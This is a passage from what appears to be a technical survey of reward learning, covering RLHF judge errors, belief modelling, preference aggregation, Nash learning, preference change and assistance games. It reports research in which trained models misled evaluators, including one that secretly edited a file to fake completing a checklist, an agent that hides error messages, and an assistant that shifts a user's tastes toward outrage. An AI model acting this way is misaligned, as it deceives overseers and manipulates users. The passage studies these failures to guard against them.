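A policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse must therefore have a larger $\bar E^+$ or a smaller $\bar E^-$. The result also applies to DPO.

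A judge's errors depend on how well their beliefs match what the policy does. If an ideal reasoner knew the policy exactly, their errors would average to zero. But judges with the right level of suspicion for the original policy may be too trusting once training has taught it to hide failures.

### Interpreting feedback through the judge's beliefs

A learner that knows what judges believe when they see each observation can account for those beliefs when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes identifies the true total reward up to a constant, but in other cases some ambiguity remains. In the graphics example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent turned off error messages. If a judge who sees a success thinks both cases are equally likely, the feedback reveals only their average value. An average of 10 could mean that both are worth 10,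 or that an open success is worth 0 and one with error messages turned off is worth 20. A learner that settled on the second pair of values could go on hiding errors even with a perfect model of the judge.

In general, a change to the reward has no effect on the feedback if it averages to zero under the judge's beliefs for every observation. Lang and colleagues tested four versions of their two examples with a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF didn't find the best policy in any of the four, while a version that modelled the judge's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that case still left the reward ambiguous.

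*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of a few features that people care about, because real people don't hold detailed beliefs about every state of a computer. In one of the paper's examples, people evaluate code that may be valid and may contain a security vulnerability. Suppose a judge sees that one program is valid but misses its vulnerability, and scores it 1. The judge then notices a vulnerability in another valid program and scores it −4. A learner that knows what the judge noticed can infer that validity is worth 1 and a vulnerability −5, so the first program is really worth −4.

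Without the second program, the weight on vulnerabilities could be anything, including +5. The judge has to notice some vulnerabilities, though not all of them, and the learner has to know which ones the judge missed. More precisely, the true features of every behaviour must be a weighted combination of the features that judges believed they saw in the observations.

To apply this to complex tasks, Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a capable AI model instead of a hand-written list of features. Let $\hat\epsilon(o)$ represent what the judge believes after seeing $o$, and let $\hat\lambda(\xi)$ represent the full behaviour $\xi$. The learner fits weights $w$ so that $w^\top\hat\epsilon(o)$ matches the judge's scores, then uses the same weights to score what really happened, as $w^\top\hat\lambda(\xi)$.

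Representing the judge's beliefs is the hard part. If the judge lacks information, engineers can show the model only what the judge saw. This differs from ordinary RLHF only in the reward model's input during training, so it would be fairly easy to test. If the judge sees everything but doesn't understand it, the model has to reproduce that misunderstanding. Otherwise, a model that recognised a vulnerability the judge had missed could wrongly infer that the judge liked vulnerabilities. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments.

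### When people approve of falsehoods

Experimental evidence suggests that people make such mistakes when they judge language models. Lang and Forré cite 2024 work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF misled people who had limited time or expertise. These people judged computer programs and answers to questions, and came to believe that the models performed better than they did. In another experiment from that year, a model secretly edited a file and convinced a simulated evaluator that it had completed a checklist. Only the first experiment involved human judges, so it is better evidence of systematic error in human ratings.

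Fein and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that reward models give lower scores to hesitant answers is indirect evidence that labellers mistake confidence for accuracy. But a reward model could also acquire this bias from its pretraining, so we can't use its scores to estimate how often people make the mistake.

Researchers can measure such errors on questions with known answers. Suppose they find that 95% of people choose a confident answer over a hesitant one when the confident answer is right, and 70% still choose it when it is wrong. On a new question, seven out of ten people choose the confident answer. A standard reward model would treat this as evidence for that answer. But a learner given the error rates would treat it as evidence against, because nine or ten people would probably have chosen the confident answer if it were right, and about seven if it were wrong. If both answers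 were equally likely to be right beforehand, the odds are now about 25 to 1 in favour of the hesitant answer.

This hypothetical learner has used people's mistakes to find the right answer, but it has made two assumptions. First, it assumes that people make the same errors on questions researchers can't check as on questions they can. This is riskiest for difficult questions, where human feedback is also hardest to replace. Second, it assumes that people want the correct answer. That is reasonable for medical advice, but someone who approves of an overgenerous review of their poem may have been fooled by it, or may have wanted encouragement more than accuracy. Researchers can use an answer key to establish that the praise was undeserved, but not whether the person wanted encouragement or accuracy.

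## Is there one fixed function to be learned?

The methods described so far treat people's answers as imperfect evidence about one stable reward function. Such a function may not exist, even if everyone answers without mistakes, because people want different things, and one person may want different things at different times.

### Three people and a cycle

Ana, Bob and Carla each rank three answers, A, B and C, without error.

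| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Bob | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. No reward function can agree with every majority, because it would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$.

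If three people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by a two-to-one majority, then each preference has log-odds of 0.69. A Bradley–Terry reward would need three gaps of 0.69 around the cycle, or 2.08 in total, but the gaps of any reward function add up to zero around a cycle, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50% split on every pair. Three people who didn't care which answer they got would produce the same fitted reward.

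*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, a reward function can agree with the majority on every pair of responses if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. It also proves that when three or more people rank responses at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. It concludes that reward-based methods cannot fully capture human preferences.

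The second result is weaker evidence about whole populations than about small panels. In the more general model, each person builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing a response with probability proportional to a fixed weight. A very large population of such people would prefer one response to another exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. The cycles appear because many pairs of responses are nearly tied, and a panel of fixed size is too small to show reliably which response in each pair the population prefers.

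A larger reward model does not remove a real cycle, and may make it more visible. If the network can't distinguish A from C, it gives them the same score regardless of the votes between them. Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of the reward model's loss is the sum of the loss from failing to distinguish responses and the loss from disagreements that no single score can fit. In their experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, richer representations reduced the first loss and raised the second. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

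### What a pooled fit returns

When people disagree, the Bradley–Terry fit still returns a ranking. At the best fit the gradient is zero, which for every response $y$ means

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

Here $z$ is a response drawn at random from those in the comparisons, and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of answers that favour $y$ over $z$. The left side rises with $r(y)$, so the fitted rewards rank the responses by their average win rate. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives the same ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF, assuming that each response can have any score and that every pair is equally likely to appear.

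*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with an example in which three people rank A above B above C and two rank B above C above A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

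A majority puts A first, but B gets the highest reward. Without C in the comparisons, A would beat B 60 to 40. The three people who put A first could also make A win by claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%.

The result is defensible because B is nobody's last choice, while two people like A least. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favouring this sort of broadly acceptable compromise. The sensitivity to C is harder to defend. If the policy that generates the comparisons happens to produce many paraphrases of C, B's lead grows even though nobody's opinion has changed.

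Engineers can get a different rule without changing the loss by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The reward then ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, and A comes first. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward restricted to a weighted sum of features can do worse than either rule, ranking one response below another even though everyone prefers the first.

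### How far below the best average?

Neither rule measures how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students.

Suppose that reading about the grant leaves the richer 80% of users 1 point worse off each and the poorer 20% 20 points better off each. Including the information then raises the average by 3.2 points. If every user answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, 27% of the richer users' answers and nearly all of the poorer users' answers favour including it, or 42% of answers overall. The pooled fit therefore gives the information a reward of −0.34, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. As discussed earlier, one person's errors can reveal the strength of a preference, but the share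 of a student's answers that favour including the grant can't exceed 100%, even if the student gains 20 points.

The same 42% could come from identical users who each lose 0.34 points, in which case leaving the information out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people differ in ways the data don't record, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from their comparisons.

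Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this can cost. They put each person's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and let everyone answer with the same reliability $\lambda$. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could reach, divided by the average that the method's policy achieves, in the worst case. If each person answers one question, then even with unlimited people no method can guarantee a distortion below

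$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}},$$

which is about 5 at $\lambda = 10$. To see why, let 32% of people value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 68% value that answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. At $\lambda = 10$ every pair then splits 50–50, so the votes don't show which answer is special. Its average utility is 0.32, compared with 0.07 for each of the others.

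Without a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that expression, or 25 at $\lambda = 10$, and for large $\lambda$ it can be about $\lambda$. With a limit on KL divergence, it can grow exponentially in $\lambda$. The bad cases arise when most comparisons involve a response C that the reference policy almost never gives. The fitted reward then ranks two other responses, A and B, mostly by how often each is preferred to C, but the trained policy has to choose between A and B.

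Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to this mismatch. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips the rewards, and find that its distortion grows only in proportion to $\lambda$ when the compared responses come from the reference policy. This is the best possible up to a constant factor. So disagreement alone doesn't make RLHF a bad way to raise average utility, though a factor of $\lambda$ can still be large. All these figures are for worst cases, and they depend on the assumption that a utility of 0.5 means the same for one person as for another.

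### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

One response is to predict a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, as in the model with fixed thresholds described earlier, and the probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

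where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives each response a probability for each of several fixed scores. The spread represents disagreement, so it need not shrink as data accumulate.

They tested both on HH-RLHF, in which some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The test paired a safe response with a harmful one that a jailbroken model had given.

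| Labels and scoring | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of the distribution over fixed scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the result of ranking each response by the first percentile of its score distribution, a pessimistic estimate. The improvement comes from using this percentile instead of the average, since the same model's average score was higher for the harmful response 32.1% of the time.

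However, caution penalises anything that people disagree about. In the Pell Grant example the pessimistic score would be −1, so the chatbot would avoid giving the information even more strongly than before. Engineers can use a distribution to see that a response is contested, but they still have to find out who disagrees and why.

Personalisation goes further by fitting a separate reward function to each person or group. Three reward functions would represent Ana, Bob and Carla perfectly. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual approach clusters annotators by demographics or answers and fits one reward function to each cluster. Other methods describe each user by a few numbers, such as weights on shared reward components, and estimate these numbers from a handful of comparisons.

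These methods need several answers from the same person. One answer per person gives a 50% split between A and B both when everyone is indifferent and when half the people strongly prefer each. A second, similar question helps distinguish the two cases, because indifferent people often switch sides and people with strong preferences rarely do. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population.

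A personalised system can also narrow what its users read and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation does not help where everyone has to receive the same answer, as with a school textbook or a public notice.

### A policy that no rival beats

Nash learning from human feedback drops the reward altogether. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. Because it doesn't give each response a separate score, it can represent cycles. They then look for the policy

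$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In practice the policy trains against a mixture of itself and its earlier versions, with a KL penalty.

For Ana, Bob and Carla, the solution is to give each of A, B and C a third of the time. Any rival policy then wins exactly half its contests, whereas a policy that always gave A would lose to C two times out of three. In the five-person example, A beats both alternatives, so the solution is to always give A.

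The mixture also changes smoothly with the population. If people like Ana make up 34% and people like Bob and Carla 33% each, the mixture is 34% A, 32% B and 34% C. A pooled reward ranks A slightly ahead, and with a weak enough KL penalty the policy gives A every time. In a three-option test reported in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), some settings of a reward-based learner likewise settled too early on an arbitrary option. Updating the reward model more often made training unstable.

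The strongest argument for Nash learning is Gölz and colleagues' proof that it achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without a KL limit and whatever the mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. But it is still a form of majority rule. In the Pell Grant example, 58% of answers favour leaving the information out, so Nash learning leaves it out too. Liu, Long and colleagues present the method as a way to preserve minority preferences, but by their own theorem it mixes responses only when no response beats all others by majority. So if 51% of people rank the same answer first, the other 49% never get the answer they prefer.

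There are also practical drawbacks. The preference model has to process pairs of responses, and the policy is trained against a changing opponent instead of a fixed score. A user may also get different answers to the same question on different days, which is fine for a story but awkward for medical advice.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Learning a separate reward function for each person still assumes that each person has a fixed one. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a likely small win over a bet with an unlikely large win, then put a higher price on the second bet. A reward model fitted to their choices would rank the two bets in the opposite order from a model fitted to their prices. Many psychologists conclude that people partly construct their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings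 to mind.

The wording of a labelling task can have a similar effect. A person comparing two replies to a risky question may pick the detailed one when asked which is more helpful and the refusal when asked which is more harmless, and neither answer is a mistake. When asked only which is better, the same person has to decide on the spot how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. The effect has limits, though, since no wording is likely to make people prefer code that crashes.

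Some options may have no common scale at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that representing values by a utility function neglects this possibility. Consider someone who picks a funny eulogy over a solemn one half the time. Correcting a clumsy sentence in the funny version makes a draft that they prefer to the old one 95% of the time, yet they still split evenly between the corrected draft and the solemn one. No Bradley–Terry reward fits these answers. The even split between the original drafts implies a gap of 0, the correction implies a gap of 2.9, and so the corrected draft should beat the solemn one 95% of the time. (Errors that affect both funny versions alike could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that the values are incommensurable.)

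*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises the related objection that preferences mix values with other signals and omit the reasons behind them. Researchers have proposed ways to remove these other signals, such as ignoring choices made under addiction. Each method needs a judgement from outside the preference data about which choices to ignore.

### When the system changes what people want

Preferences also change over time, and a system that talks to someone every day can influence how they change. For example, a news assistant's user might start out valuing a day of analysis at 2 points and a day of outrage at 1. After one day of outrage, the user's tastes shift, and from then on analysis is worth 1 point and outrage 5. The totals over ten days depend on which tastes are used to score each day.

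| Tastes used for scoring | Ten days of analysis | Ten days of outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | 20 | 10 |
| Those on each day | 20 | 46 |
| Those after the shift | 10 | 50 |

An assistant that maximises its user's approval each day will change the user's tastes. Scoring the assistant by the user's initial tastes prevents this, but the same rule would penalise a music teacher whose pupil comes to love jazz. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models such cases with a family of reward functions and lets the system's actions affect which one the person holds. It compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system impractically cautious.

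The problem is milder when the system changes only what people expect. A customer may approve of a shopping assistant's advice at first and regret the purchase a week later. *RLHS* (2025) therefore simulates the consequences of an answer before collecting feedback on it, and reports better results than training on immediate judgements. This helps when hindsight corrects a false belief, but it doesn't settle whether to serve the news reader's earlier or later tastes, since the reader may look back on the outrage with satisfaction.

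### What a single number leaves out

Some goals don't fit a scalar reward even when one person holds them firmly and never changes. Suppose a delivery robot spends equal time in two towns and should drive on the same side of the road in both, no matter which side. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards in the two towns, and $L$ and $R$ for left and right. Adding up the totals for the two consistent policies gives

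$$[r_1(L)+r_2(L)] + [r_1(R)+r_2(R)] = [r_1(L)+r_2(R)] + [r_1(R)+r_2(L)],$$

and the right side is the sum for the two inconsistent policies. The consistent policies therefore can't both score higher than both inconsistent ones. The goal becomes expressible if the state includes a memory of which side the robot used in the other town.

A language model's reward has the same limitation across prompts. It scores one response to one prompt, so it can't measure whether the model treats two equally qualified job applicants alike, which depends on two responses. The reward alone also never favours variety. If two stories each have a reward of 3, a policy that alternates between them averages 3, the same as one that always produces the first. The KL penalty preserves some variety, but only what the reference policy already had.

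These examples show limits on what a reward can express under a given description of the task, but engineers can often expand that description. For instance, they could score batches of responses together, though people would then have to judge whole batches.

### A summary for a limited task

People who defend reward models on practical grounds accept most of this. They argue that a reward model for summarising Reddit posts only has to rank summaries well enough that training on it produces better ones, even if it doesn't represent anyone's values. People can check for that improvement by comparing the new summaries with the old.

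Theory gives this defence some support. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled fit ranks responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. The assumption about departures is plausible when labellers differ mainly in small matters of taste. The result from Oko and colleagues gives a second reason for confidence when the comparisons come from the policy that engineers are about to train.

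The defence is convincing where most people want roughly the same thing and each interaction is short. It is much weaker for the college chatbot, whose average approval rating would hide a large loss to poorer students, and for an assistant that one person uses for years and that helps shape the tastes they judge it by. Comparing new outputs with old ones wouldn't reveal either problem, because the same kind of feedback would be used for both training and testing.

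### Staying uncertain and asking

In an assistance game, the system remains uncertain about the reward while it acts, whereas RLHF usually trains the policy on a single fitted reward. A person and an assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible reward function, updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does, and chooses actions, including asking questions, by their expected reward.

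For example, an assistant tidying a computer estimates an 80% chance that the user wants the old drafts deleted. Deleting them is worth 10 if the user wants that and −50 if not, for an average of −2. Leaving them alone is worth 0. Asking first subtracts 1 for bothering the user, but lets the assistant delete only when the user wants it, so it is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 1 = 7$ on average. At 99% confidence, the assistant deletes without asking, because that is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 8.9. If a pooled reward captures only that 80% of people prefer deletion, a policy trained on it might delete the drafts without asking.

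*AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this design removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's success depends on the true reward and not on the person's feedback. The two obstacles it names are planning under uncertainty about the reward, which researchers had considered intractable, and the need for a model that predicts how people respond to the assistant's actions. The paper shows that reinforcement learning can solve a complex game of this kind, in which the assistant helps someone build structures in Minecraft. Using this approach to train language models is still a proposal.

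The need for a model of people is the more serious obstacle. Suppose users click "yes" to every question without reading it. An assistant that trusts the answer deletes the drafts every time and averages $-2 - 1 = -3$, which is worse than doing nothing. An assistant with an accurate model of these users would ignore the click and leave the drafts alone. RLHF also relies on a model of people, the link function, but this model only has to explain how they compare finished responses. An assistance game needs a model that predicts their behaviour throughout an interaction, and the planner–reward problem described earlier applies to all of that behaviour.

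Uncertainty about the reward helps only if one of the rewards under consideration is right. The usual assistance game has one person with one fixed reward, so it doesn't model a news reader whose tastes the assistant is changing. It also doesn't settle conflicts between people. An assistant working for Ana, Bob and Carla could learn all three rankings perfectly by asking questions and would still need a rule for choosing between A, B and C.
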